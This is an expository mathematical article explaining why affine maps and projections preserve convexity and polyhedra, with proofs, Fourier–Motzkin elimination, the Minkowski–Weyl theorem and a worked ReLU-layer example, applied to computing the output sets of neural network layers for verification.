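# Why affine maps and projections preserve polyhedra and convexity, and how this describes the outputs of neural network layers

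## Polyhedra, affine maps and the layers of a neural network

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. A solid triangle in the plane is a polyhedron defined by three inequalities. A cube, a strip between two parallel lines and a single point are also polyhedra. An affine map multiplies a point by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, so it can rotate, stretch, flatten or shift a figure but cannot bend it. Affine maps send polyhedra to polyhedra. Each layer of a typical neural network applies an affine map to a list of numbers and then a simple non-linear function to the result. The geometry of polyhedra therefore helps determine which activations (lists of output numbers) a layer can produce from a given set of inputs.

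People ask this because they want guarantees that testing cannot give. Running a network on a test input shows only how it behaves on that input. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the input space is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail elsewhere. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example with handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the network should give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a fixed image c. This set is infinite if brightness can take any real value in that range. Even with only 256 grey levels per pixel, at least 26 levels lie within 0.1 of any given level, so the set contains at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than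 1,100 digits.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general problem as deciding whether a property ψ holds for f(x) for every x in the input set X. Let Y be the set of acceptable outputs and f(X) the set of all outputs f(x) with x in X. The property holds for every input in X exactly when f(X) lies inside Y, so if f(X) is known, one comparison can settle infinitely many cases. Current software takes this approach. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that computes with sets of inputs, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes CORA, which encloses the output of each layer in turn. An enclosure can be enough to prove the property, because if a set containing f(X) lies inside Y, then f(X) does too.

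### Convex sets and polyhedra

A set C is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, expresses this as the condition that if x and y belong to C, then so does θx + (1 − θ)y for every θ between 0 and 1. A solid disc is convex, but an L-shaped region is not. For example, removing the part of the square [0, 2]² where both coordinates exceed 1 leaves an L-shaped region that contains (2, 1) and (1, 2) but not their midpoint (1.5, 1.5).

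The convex hull of a set S, written conv(S), is the smallest convex set that contains S. For nails in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. For the L-shaped room, the hull fills in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). *Polytopes, polyhedra, and the Farkas lemma* (Nathanson, 2022) gives two equivalent descriptions of the hull of a non-empty set S: the intersection of all convex sets that contain S, and the set of all convex combinations of points of S. A convex combination is a weighted average λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

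A closed half-space is the solution set of one linear inequality aᵀx ≤ b, where a is a non-zero vector and b is a number. In the plane, it consists of a line and everything on one side of it. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 defines a closed half-space. The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary and points out of the half-space.

A polyhedron is an intersection of finitely many closed half-spaces. It can be written as {x : Ax ≤ b}, where each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of b give one inequality. For example, the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 describe a triangle, and the first two alone describe a quarter of the plane. An equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, so lines and points are also polyhedra. Every polyhedron is convex, because if two points satisfy an inequality aᵀx ≤ b, so does any weighted average of them.

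Here, a polytope is a bounded polyhedron, meaning one that fits inside some ball. The triangle is a polytope, but the quarter-plane is not. *Notes on Convex Sets, Polytopes, Polyhedra, Combinatorial Topology, Voronoi Diagrams* (2008) makes the same distinction, whereas Liu and colleagues define a polytope simply as an intersection of half-spaces.

Input sets can be bounded or unbounded polyhedra. The images whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1 form a cube in 784 dimensions, a polytope defined by two inequalities per pixel, or 1,568 in all. Albarghouthi also discusses a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. One property covers every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own velocity is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. Each of these three conditions defines a half-space. On their own, they define an unbounded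 polyhedron because they set no upper limit on the distance.

The closure of a set is the set together with all its limit points, the points that members of the set approach as closely as one likes. For example, the closure of the disc x₁² + x₂² < 1 is the disc with its rim included. Polyhedra already contain their limit points because their inequalities use ≤ rather than <. For a classifier, however, Liu and colleagues require the score of the correct label to be strictly greater than every other score. With two labels, the acceptable set is y₁ > y₂, a half-plane without its boundary line. Strictly speaking, only its closure y₁ ≥ y₂, which includes ties, is a polyhedron.

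### Affine maps, images and preimages

An affine map has the form f(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If b is zero, the map is linear. Writers on neural networks often say "linear" in both cases, and Albarghouthi's definition of a linear function includes the constant term. The map f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) shifts the top edge of the unit square one unit to the right, turning the square into a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). Adding b = (5, 0) would move the parallelogram five units to the right without changing its shape.

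The image of a set S under f, written f(S), is the set of all points f(x) with x in S. The preimage of a set C, written f⁻¹(C), is the set of all x that f sends into C; f need not have an inverse. For example, the map g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ from the plane to the line sends the unit square onto the interval [0, 2]. The preimage of [0, 1] under g is the strip 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which extends to infinity in two directions even though the interval is bounded. Boyd and colleagues state that images and preimages of convex sets under affine maps are convex. The next section proves this from the fact that an affine map sends segments to segments.

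A linear projection is a linear map that drops some coordinates, such as (x₁, x₂) ↦ x₁. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3) projects onto the interval [0, 2] of the horizontal axis. A number x₁ lies in this interval exactly when (x₁, x₂) is in the triangle for at least one x₂. Projecting a polyhedron therefore means finding the values of the remaining coordinates for which its system of inequalities has a solution in the dropped coordinates. Many texts also use "projection" for the map that sends each point to the closest point of a fixed closed convex set. That map, called nearest-point projection here, is usually not affine.

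### Layers and networks

A layer takes a vector x, computes z = Wx + b, and applies an activation function to z. The matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases, all of which are fixed after training. Each row of W and the corresponding entry of b belong to one neuron. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) call the entries of z pre-activations in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*.

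The most convenient activation function for geometry is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately:

ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU layer is the map x ↦ max(0, Wx + b), with the maximum taken in each coordinate. Some papers, including *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), count the affine map and the ReLU as two separate layers, which changes only the numbering.

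ReLU is not affine. An affine map sends midpoints to midpoints, but ReLU sends −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, and sends their midpoint 0 to 0 instead of ½. Facts about affine maps therefore apply directly only to the first step of a layer. The second step, ReLU, needs a separate argument. ReLU is also why the image of a layer is in general a finite union of polyhedra rather than a single polyhedron.

A network is a composition of layers, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁: the output of each layer is the input of the next. The final layer often omits the ReLU. Even a tiny network shows why finitely many tests prove nothing by themselves. Suppose someone has tested a network on any finite list of inputs between 0 and 1. Choose two numbers a and a + 2d in that interval with no tested input between them, and consider

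s(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d).

This function is zero up to a, climbs to the value d at a + d, falls back to zero at a + 2d and stays there. It needs one hidden layer of three neurons. At every tested input its value is 0, the same as that of a network whose output is always 0. Multiplying it by 1000/d produces a spike of height 1,000 between two tested inputs. A tester cannot distinguish the two networks from any list of test results, however long, without knowing something more about the weights.

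A network f is a composition of layers, so we can find the image of a set X one layer at a time. Set X₀ = X and let Xₖ = fₖ(Xₖ₋₁) for each layer k. Then X_L = f(X). For two layers, a vector y belongs to f₂(f₁(X)) exactly when y = f₂(f₁(x)) = f(x) for some x in X. Repeating this argument extends the result to longer networks. Albarghouthi describes the same step as lifting f from a function on points to a function on sets.

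The sets Xₖ contain whole vectors, so they capture relationships between neurons' values that a list of each neuron's range would lose. In an example from Albarghouthi, one step computes the pair (x, −x) and the next adds the two entries. For inputs in [0, 1], the pairs form a segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1), and every sum is 0. The ranges alone, [0, 1] for the first entry and [−1, 0] for the second, would allow any sum from −1 to 1.

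### A bounded input set or the whole input space

The activations a layer can produce depend on the set of inputs X, and two cases need separate treatment. In the first case, X is bounded, usually a polytope such as a small cube around an image. Mao and colleagues assume a polytope and call this common practice in certification, which proves bounds on a network's outputs. In the second case, X is the whole input space ℝⁿ. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) points to methods that identify all the outputs a ReLU network can reach from all possible inputs, and the input regions that lead to them.

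The set of values a neuron can output depends on its set of inputs. For example, the neuron max(0, 2x + 1) maps X = [0, 1] to [1, 3], but it maps the whole real line to [0, ∞), which contains values that no input in X produces.

For a later layer, "the whole input space" has to mean the input space of the network. For example, suppose a second neuron takes the output h of that neuron and computes max(0, 3 − h). Because h is never negative, the second neuron's outputs fill only the interval [0, 3]. If h could be any real number, they would include every non-negative number. Assuming that any vector can reach a layer may therefore give a set of outputs that is much too large.

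Whether to consider every input or only a bounded set depends on the purpose. A claim about every input is stronger, sometimes more than necessary. Albarghouthi calls it a very strong requirement that two image classifiers agree on every possible image, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise whose labels nobody cares about. For images, the two cases also overlap to some extent, because brightness lies between 0 and 1 and the set of all possible images is therefore a bounded cube. The distinction matters for a network whose inputs have no natural limits, and unbounded sets bring additional difficulties.

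### The worked example

One small layer will serve as the running example. It comes from Mao and colleagues, who use it as the first part of a slightly larger network in an argument about the limits of convex enclosures. The input set is the square X = [−1, 1]², a polytope with four inequalities. The layer has two neurons, with pre-activations

z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5

z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

and outputs u₁ = max(0, z₁) and u₂ = max(0, z₂). In matrix form, W has rows (−1, −1.5) and (−1, 1.5), and b = (−0.5, −0.5). Inputs and outputs are both points of the plane, so one can draw every set involved.

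At the top left corner of the square, x = (−1, 1), the first pre-activation is z₁ = 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1 and the second is z₂ = 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2. ReLU replaces the −1 with 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so the layer sends this corner to u = (0, 2).

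## Why affine maps preserve convexity

The top edge of the square in the worked example runs from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). The affine step z = Wx + b maps these endpoints to (−1, 2) and (−3, 0). The point (−0.5, 1) is a quarter of the way along the edge, and its pre-activations, (−1.5, 1.5), are a quarter of the way from (−1, 2) to (−3, 0). Every affine map preserves fractions along every segment in this way, so it maps convex sets to convex sets.

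Let f(x) = Ax + b, let x and y be any two points, and let t be a number between 0 and 1. The point a fraction t of the way from x to y is (1 − t)x + ty, and

f((1 − t)x + ty) = A((1 − t)x + ty) + b

= (1 − t)Ax + tAy + b

= (1 − t)(Ax + b) + t(Ay + b)

= (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y).

The second and third lines of the proof use the fact that f is affine. The second line holds because matrix multiplication distributes over sums, unlike ReLU. The third line splits b into (1 − t)b + tb, which is possible because the weights add up to 1. The proof therefore works even with the shift b, although f(x + y) differs from f(x) + f(y) whenever b is not zero.

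Let K be a convex set, and let u and v be two points of its image f(K). Then u = f(x) and v = f(y) for some x and y in K. The identity shows that (1 − t)u + tv is the image of (1 − t)x + ty, which belongs to K because K is convex. The segment from u to v therefore lies in f(K), so f(K) is convex. The textbook chapter *Convexity* gives this argument for linear maps and applies it to projections.

### Preimages by substitution

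The proof for preimages is shorter and doesn't require f to be invertible. Let Q be a convex set in the output space, and suppose f(x) and f(y) are in Q. By the identity, f((1 − t)x + ty) lies on the segment between f(x) and f(y), which is contained in Q because Q is convex. Hence (1 − t)x + ty is in the preimage of Q.

For a polyhedron {y : Cy ≤ d} there is also a formula. A point x belongs to the preimage exactly when C(Ax + b) ≤ d, and moving the constant to the other side gives

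f⁻¹({y : Cy ≤ d}) = {x : CAx ≤ d − Cb}.

Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, prove that the preimage of a polyhedron under an affine map is also a polyhedron. Each inequality on the outputs becomes one inequality on the inputs, so the preimage never needs more inequalities than the original polyhedron.

In the worked example, the half-plane z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0 is −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 in standard form, so C = (−1, −1) and d = 0. Then CW = (2, 0) and Cb = 1, so the preimage is 2x₁ ≤ −1, or x₁ ≤ −0.5, with no constraint on x₂.

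Sometimes every variable cancels when an affine map is substituted into a linear inequality. The map h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ + 2x₂) sends the whole plane onto the line y₂ = 2y₁. Substituting it into y₂ − 2y₁ ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −1, which no input satisfies, and substituting it into y₂ − 2y₁ ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ 1, which every input satisfies. The preimages are the empty set and the whole plane, and both count as polyhedra.

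Suppose a network's final layer has no ReLU and computes two scores, y₁ = v₁ᵀh + c₁ and y₂ = v₂ᵀh + c₂, from the last hidden activations h. Substituting these formulas into the condition y₁ ≥ y₂ gives (v₁ − v₂)ᵀh ≥ c₂ − c₁. Unless v₁ = v₂, this inequality defines a half-space, and one can check whether the possible hidden activations lie in it without computing the set of possible scores.

### Convex hulls and vertices

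The identity extends from two points to any finite number. If the weights λ₁, …, λₖ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

f(λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ) = λ₁f(x₁) + … + λₖf(xₖ),

again because λ₁b + … + λₖb = b. Applying f to all the convex combinations that make up conv(S) produces exactly the convex combinations of points of f(S), so

f(conv(S)) = conv(f(S)).

*Polyhedra and Polytopes*, a chapter on the two ways of describing a polytope, derives the identity f(conv(S)) = conv(f(S)) this way. A second proof uses only the convexity of images and preimages. The set f(conv(S)) is convex and contains f(S), so it contains conv(f(S)), the smallest convex set that does. Conversely, the preimage of conv(f(S)) is convex and contains S, so it contains conv(S), which means f maps conv(S) into conv(f(S)).

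For polytopes, the identity means that finitely many points determine the image. *Polyhedra and Polytopes* also proves the theorem, usually attributed to Weyl and Minkowski, that a polytope is the convex hull of its finitely many vertices and that, conversely, the convex hull of finitely many points is a polytope. If P has vertices v₁, …, vₖ, then f(P) is the convex hull of f(v₁), …, f(vₖ), so it is also a polytope. Every vertex of f(P) is the image of a vertex of P, but some vertices of P may map to points that are not vertices of f(P). For example, the map g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ sends the corners of the unit square to 0, 1, 1 and 2, but only 0 and 2 are vertices of the image [0, 2].

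A polytope can have too many vertices to map one by one. The cube of inputs around a 784-pixel picture has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits. However, each point of the output depends on only a few of them. *Convexity* proves Carathéodory's theorem, that each point in the convex hull of a set in ℝᵐ is a convex combination of at most m + 1 points of the set. For a layer of ten neurons, each vector of pre-activations in the output is therefore a convex combination of the images of at most eleven corners, though different vectors may need different corners.

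### The image of the square

The worked example has only four corners:

| Corner of the square | Pre-activations (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, −3) |
| (−1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The image of the square is the hull of the four points on the right, a parallelogram. Adding and subtracting the formulas for the two neurons gives its inequalities:

z₁ + z₂ = −2x₁ − 1 and z₁ − z₂ = −3x₂.

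Since x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, the image satisfies

−3 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and −3 ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3.

Conversely, any z that satisfies these inequalities comes from the input x₁ = −(z₁ + z₂ + 1)/2, x₂ = −(z₁ − z₂)/3, which lies in the square. The inequalities therefore describe the image exactly. We could solve for x because W is invertible. The next section covers matrices that are not invertible.

The parallelogram here is a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees. Its area is 12, three times that of the square, because the determinant of W is −3. Each neuron's pre-activation ranges from −3 to 2, and these two ranges define a box of area 25. The box contains the point (2, 2), but no input in the square can produce it, because z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. This bound also means that the two pre-activations are never both above 0.5.

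### What an affine map does to dimension

The product Ax is a combination of the columns of A, with the coordinates of x as coefficients. The set of all such combinations is the column space of A, and its dimension is the rank of A. Every output Ax + b therefore lies in the column space shifted by b. In the worked example, the columns (−1, −1) and (−1.5, 1.5) are not multiples of each other, so the column space is the whole plane and shifting it by b leaves it unchanged.

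Suppose instead that the second neuron had weights (−2, −3), twice those of the first, and the same bias of −0.5. Both columns of the matrix would be multiples of (1, 2), so the image of the square would be the segment from (−3, −5.5) to (2, 4.5), which lies on the line z₂ = 2z₁ + 0.5. The segment is still a polytope, but its inequality description now includes an equation.

An affine map can lower the dimension of a set but never raise it. If the input set contains a small ball, as a full-dimensional cube does, the dimension of its image equals the rank of A. In a layer with 784 inputs and ten neurons, A has rank at most ten, so the input can change in at least 774 independent directions without affecting the pre-activations. In a layer with two inputs and a hundred neurons, the pre-activations all lie within a single plane in 100-dimensional space.

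### Unions and perspective maps

The image of a union is the union of the images, so an affine map sends a union of convex sets to a union of convex sets. Neither union has to be convex. For example, x ↦ 2x maps {0, 1} to {0, 2}. An affine map that reduces dimension can send a nonconvex set to a convex one, as when the L-shaped region described earlier projects onto the interval [0, 2]. An invertible affine map can't make a nonconvex set convex, because its inverse is also affine and would send the convex image back to a convex set.

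Some maps preserve convexity without being affine. The perspective map P(x, s) = x/s, for a vector x and a number s > 0, works like a pinhole camera, which shrinks objects in proportion to their distance s. Take two points (x, s) and (y, r), and the point a fraction t of the way between them. Its image is

((1 − t)x + ty) / ((1 − t)s + tr) = (1 − μ)(x/s) + μ(y/r), where μ = tr / ((1 − t)s + tr).

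As t runs from 0 to 1, μ does too, so the image is the whole segment from x/s to y/r. The map therefore sends convex sets to convex sets. But μ generally differs from t, so the map can change proportions along a segment. For example, with x = (0, 0), s = 1 and y = (3, 3), r = 3, the endpoints map to (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the midpoint maps to (0.75, 0.75). Preserving convexity requires only that segments map to segments, but affine maps also preserve the proportions along them.

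Boyd and colleagues state the same result for images and preimages under the larger family of maps (Ax + b)/(cᵀx + d), on the half-space where the denominator is positive. The second proof of the hull identity therefore also applies to these maps, so they send any polytope inside that half-space to a polytope. *Order isomorphisms on convex functions in windows* (Artstein-Avidan, Florentin and Milman, 2015) calls these maps fractional linear and explains why they do not extend to the whole space. If c is not zero, the denominator is zero on a hyperplane. The map sends two rays that leave one point of that hyperplane in different directions to parallel half-lines, so no image of the point could lie on both.

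On the whole space, affine maps have little competition. The fundamental theorem of affine geometry, as Artstein-Avidan and Slomka (2016), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Affine and Projective Geometry Revisited*, summarise it, states roughly that a one-to-one map of ℝⁿ onto itself that sends every line to a line must be affine. (In one dimension there is only one line, so the theorem needs n ≥ 2.) Checking a few directions may not be enough. Their example is

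(x₁, x₂, x₃) ↦ (x₁ + x₃(x₁ − x₂), x₂ + x₃(x₁ − x₂), x₃),

which sends every line in four different directions to a line. It still bends the segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1) into an arc of a parabola, and an arc is not convex.

### Two half-lines at a right angle

ReLU layers are continuous, and they are affine on each of finitely many pieces. That is not enough to preserve convexity. Consider

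f(x) = (max(0, x), max(0, −x)),

a layer with one input, two neurons with weights 1 and −1, and no biases. The affine step sends the real line to the line z₂ = −z₁, which is convex. After the ReLU, an input x ≥ 0 gives (x, 0) and an input x ≤ 0 gives (0, −x). The image consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle at the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (½, ½), because at least one of the two outputs is always zero.

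The segment proof still works for any segment that stays on one side of zero. It fails for the segment from −1 to 1, whose midpoint maps to (0, 0). The example also needs both neurons, because a single ReLU neuron is a continuous function with one output, and by the intermediate value theorem such a function maps every convex set to an interval, which is convex.

Preimages can also fail to be convex. The preimage of the half-plane u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1 is the set of inputs with |x| ≥ 1, which consists of two separate rays. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the preimage of a polyhedron under a continuous, piecewise affine function is a finite union of polyhedra, in this case the two rays.

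The hull identity fails too. On the input set [−1, 1], the outputs at the two ends are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their hull is the slanted segment between them. The true image consists of two unit segments along the axes and shares only its end points with that hull. Evaluating the layer at the vertices of the input set and taking the hull of the results would therefore miss almost every output, including (0, 0), which the layer produces at x = 0.

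## Why projections and affine images of polyhedra are polyhedra

An affine image of a polyhedron is convex, but convexity alone does not make it a polyhedron. A disc, for example, is convex, but no finite list of linear inequalities describes it, because the boundary of a polyhedron in the plane consists of finitely many straight pieces and a circle contains no straight piece. We still have to prove that finitely many linear inequalities describe every affine image of a polyhedron.

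For polytopes, mapping the vertices is enough to show that the image is a polytope. That argument doesn't cover unbounded polyhedra, such as the set of aircraft inputs with no upper limit on distance, and it produces a list of points rather than inequalities. Fourier–Motzkin elimination, an algorithm that removes one coordinate at a time, works for both bounded and unbounded polyhedra and produces the inequalities. Joseph Fourier and Theodore Motzkin proposed it independently, in 1827 and 1936, according to *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (Jing, Moreno Maza and Talaashrafi, 2018).

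### Eliminating one variable

Let P be a polyhedron whose points have the form (x, t), where t is the coordinate to drop and x holds all the others. The projection of P is the set of all x for which some t puts (x, t) in P. Sort the inequalities of P by the coefficient of t:

- If the coefficient is positive, dividing by it gives an upper bound t ≤ u(x), where u is an affine function of x.
- If the coefficient is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives a lower bound t ≥ ℓ(x).
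- If the coefficient is zero, the inequality concerns x alone.

The new system keeps the inequalities that involve only x and adds ℓ(x) ≤ u(x) for every pair of a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on t. The variable t no longer appears.

In the worked example, the affine step sends the square to the parallelogram −3 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, −3 ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3. Consider the piece of it where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. There the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the ReLU sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0), and the possible outputs depend only on which values z₁ can take. To find them, eliminate z₂. The piece has six inequalities. Two are lower bounds on z₂, namely −3 − z₁ and z₁ − 3. Three are upper bounds, namely 1 − z₁, z₁ + 3 and 0. The last inequality, z₁ ≥ 0, does not involve z₂. The pairs give six conditions:

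| Lower bound on z₂ | Upper bound on z₂ | Condition on z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 − z₁ | 1 − z₁ | −3 ≤ 1, always true |
| −3 − z₁ | z₁ + 3 | z₁ ≥ −3 |
| −3 − z₁ | 0 | z₁ ≥ −3 |
| z₁ − 3 | 1 − z₁ | z₁ ≤ 2 |
| z₁ − 3 | z₁ + 3 | −3 ≤ 3, always true |
| z₁ − 3 | 0 | z₁ ≤ 3 |

Together with z₁ ≥ 0, they leave 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, so the layer's outputs on this piece fill the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The original six inequalities became seven, but five of those are redundant.

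### Why the new system describes the projection

If (x, t) is in P, then ℓ(x) ≤ t ≤ u(x) for every lower bound ℓ and every upper bound u, so x satisfies every inequality of the new system.

For the converse, suppose x satisfies the new system. Let L be the largest of the lower bounds on t at x, and U the smallest of the upper bounds. The new system requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound, so L ≤ U. Any t with L ≤ t ≤ U satisfies all the bounds, so (x, t) is in P. If P has no upper bounds on t, any t ≥ L works. If it has no lower bounds, any t ≤ U works, and if it has neither, any t works.

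At z₁ = 1 in the example, the largest lower bound on z₂ is −2 and the smallest upper bound is 0, so z₂ can be anything in [−2, 0]. At z₁ = 2 both bounds are −1, so z₂ must be −1, which gives the corner (2, −1). At z₁ = 2.5 the lower bound −0.5 exceeds the upper bound −1.5, so no z₂ works.

Finitely many bounds form finitely many pairs, so the new list is finite and the projection is a polyhedron. In particular, the projection is closed. Repeating the step drops several coordinates. Elimination uses only arithmetic and comparisons, so if the original inequalities have rational coefficients, the new ones do too.

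When every bound on the variable points the same way, there are no lower and upper bounds to pair, so every inequality containing the variable disappears. *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* (Khanna, 2026) gives the system 2x − 3y ≥ 1, 5x + 3y ≥ 1, 8x − 3y ≥ 1, x ≥ 0, 3y ≥ 0. Every inequality containing x bounds it from below, so eliminating x leaves only y ≥ 0. This is correct because, for any such y, a large enough x satisfies the other inequalities.

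Eliminating every variable leaves inequalities between numbers, and the original system has a solution exactly when they are all true. For example, x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 combine into 1 ≤ −1, so no x satisfies both. If the system has solutions, we can find one by working backwards, choosing each variable from the interval between its largest lower bound and its smallest upper bound. Khanna proves that these choices produce exactly the points of the original polyhedron.

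### From projections to affine images

Let P = {x : Cx ≤ d} and f(x) = Ax + b. The graph of f over P is the set

G = {(x, y) : Cx ≤ d, y = Ax + b}.

Let P be a polyhedron, let f(x) = Ax + b, and let G be the set of pairs (x, y) with x in P and y = Ax + b. G is a polyhedron because each equation is equivalent to two inequalities. A vector y is in f(P) exactly when (x, y) is in G for some x, so f(P) is the projection of G onto the y-coordinates. Eliminating the entries of x one by one therefore gives a description of f(P) by inequalities, even if A is not invertible or square.

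Equations make elimination easier. If an equation contains the variable to eliminate, we can solve it for that variable and substitute the result into the other constraints. The online note *Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* includes this case in its proof and notes that the step leaves one fewer constraint.

Take the variant of the worked layer in which the second neuron has twice the weights of the first, so that W is not invertible:

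z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = −2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5.

The first equation gives x₁ = −z₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5. Substituting this into the second makes x₂ cancel as well and leaves z₂ = 2z₁ + 0.5. Substituting it into −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 gives two bounds on x₂:

−(2z₁ + 3)/3 ≤ x₂ ≤ (1 − 2z₁)/3.

The square also requires −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Two lower bounds and two upper bounds form four pairs. Two of the resulting conditions are always true and the others are z₁ ≥ −3 and z₁ ≤ 2. The image is therefore

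{z : −3 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, z₂ = 2z₁ + 0.5},

which is the segment from (−3, −5.5) to (2, 4.5) that mapping the corners gave earlier.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on linear optimisation, uses the same idea to minimise a linear function cᵀx over a polyhedron. The method adds a variable x₀ = cᵀx and eliminates all the others, leaving the set of values the function takes. The smallest element of this set, if it has one, is the minimum. Replacing cᵀx with a neuron's pre-activation wᵀx + b, where w is its weights and b its bias, gives the range of that pre-activation over the polyhedron, although standard linear programming methods usually find the two ends of the range with far less computation.

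### The proof by generators

A different proof of the same fact describes polyhedra by points and directions. The Minkowski–Weyl theorem states that a non-empty set P is a polyhedron exactly when there are finitely many points v₁, …, vₖ and finitely many directions r₁, …, rₗ such that P consists of all vectors

λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ + μ₁r₁ + … + μₗrₗ,

where all the weights are non-negative and λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1. The points generate a polytope, and the directions generate a cone, a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. A polyhedron is thus a polytope plus a finitely generated cone, and conversely.

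Given such a description, an affine map is easy to apply. Since the λs add up to 1, the shift b again splits among the points, and

f(Σλᵢvᵢ + Σμⱼrⱼ) = Σλᵢf(vᵢ) + ΣμⱼArⱼ.

The points f(vᵢ) and directions Arⱼ generate the image, so it is a polyhedron by the converse half of the theorem. Only the linear part A applies to the directions, because shifting a set does not change the directions in which it extends.

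For example, the strip 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 has no vertices, but the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) generate it. The affine step of the worked layer sends the points to (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the directions to (0.5, −2.5) and (−0.5, 2.5). The image is the strip −9 ≤ 5z₁ + z₂ ≤ −3.

*Preliminaries on polyhedra and linear and integer programming*, a set of lecture notes, traces the version of the theorem for cones to results of Minkowski (1896), Farkas (1898 and 1902) and Weyl (1935). We can derive this version by elimination, starting with the cone generated by r₁, …, rₗ. This cone is the projection onto x of the polyhedron {(μ, x) : μ ≥ 0, x = Σμⱼrⱼ}, so it is a polyhedron. All the constants in this system are zero, and elimination never creates nonzero ones, so the result has the form {x : Bx ≤ 0}.

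Now let C be the cone {x : aᵢᵀx ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}. To find generators for C, let K be the cone that the vectors aᵢ generate. By the step just proved, K = {y : bⱼᵀy ≤ 0 for j = 1, …, q} for some vectors bⱼ. We show that these vectors generate C. Each aᵢ lies in K, so bⱼᵀaᵢ ≤ 0 for all i and j, and therefore every bⱼ is in C. Conversely, suppose x lies outside the cone generated by the bⱼ. That cone also has an inequality description, so some vector d satisfies dᵀx > 0 and dᵀbⱼ ≤ 0 for every j. The second condition means that d is in K, so d is a combination of the aᵢ with non-negative weights. Since dᵀx > 0, at least one aᵢᵀx is positive, so x is outside C.

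To extend the result from cones to a non-empty polyhedron {x : Ax ≤ b}, we add a coordinate s and form the cone {(x, s) : Ax ≤ sb, s ≥ 0}. The polyhedron is the slice of this cone at s = 1. The cone's generators with s > 0, rescaled to s = 1, give the polyhedron's points, and those with s = 0 give its directions. Conversely, a set described by such points and directions is the projection onto x of a polyhedron whose variables are x and the weights on those points and directions.

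The proof by generators on this route still uses elimination, but elimination can be avoided. *Another Proof of the Fact that Polyhedral Cones are Finitely Generated* shows by induction that every polyhedral cone has finitely many generators, using linear subspaces and their half-spaces as the base cases.

### What each proof computes

Elimination turns the inequalities that describe a polyhedron into inequalities that describe its image, so we can test whether a vector of pre-activations lies in the image by substituting it into each inequality. The proof by generators maps the polyhedron's generating points and directions to those of the image, using one matrix multiplication for each. Testing whether a vector lies in the image is harder in this form, because we have to find weights that combine the points and directions into that vector. But it is easy to test whether the whole image lies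 in a half-space cᵀy ≤ e, since we only need to check that cᵀf(vᵢ) ≤ e for every point vᵢ and cᵀArⱼ ≤ 0 for every direction rⱼ.

Other operations are also easier with one description than with the other. Two polyhedra given by inequalities can be intersected by combining their lists of inequalities, whereas *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* notes that intersecting two cones given by generators is harder. Software therefore often has to convert between the two descriptions.

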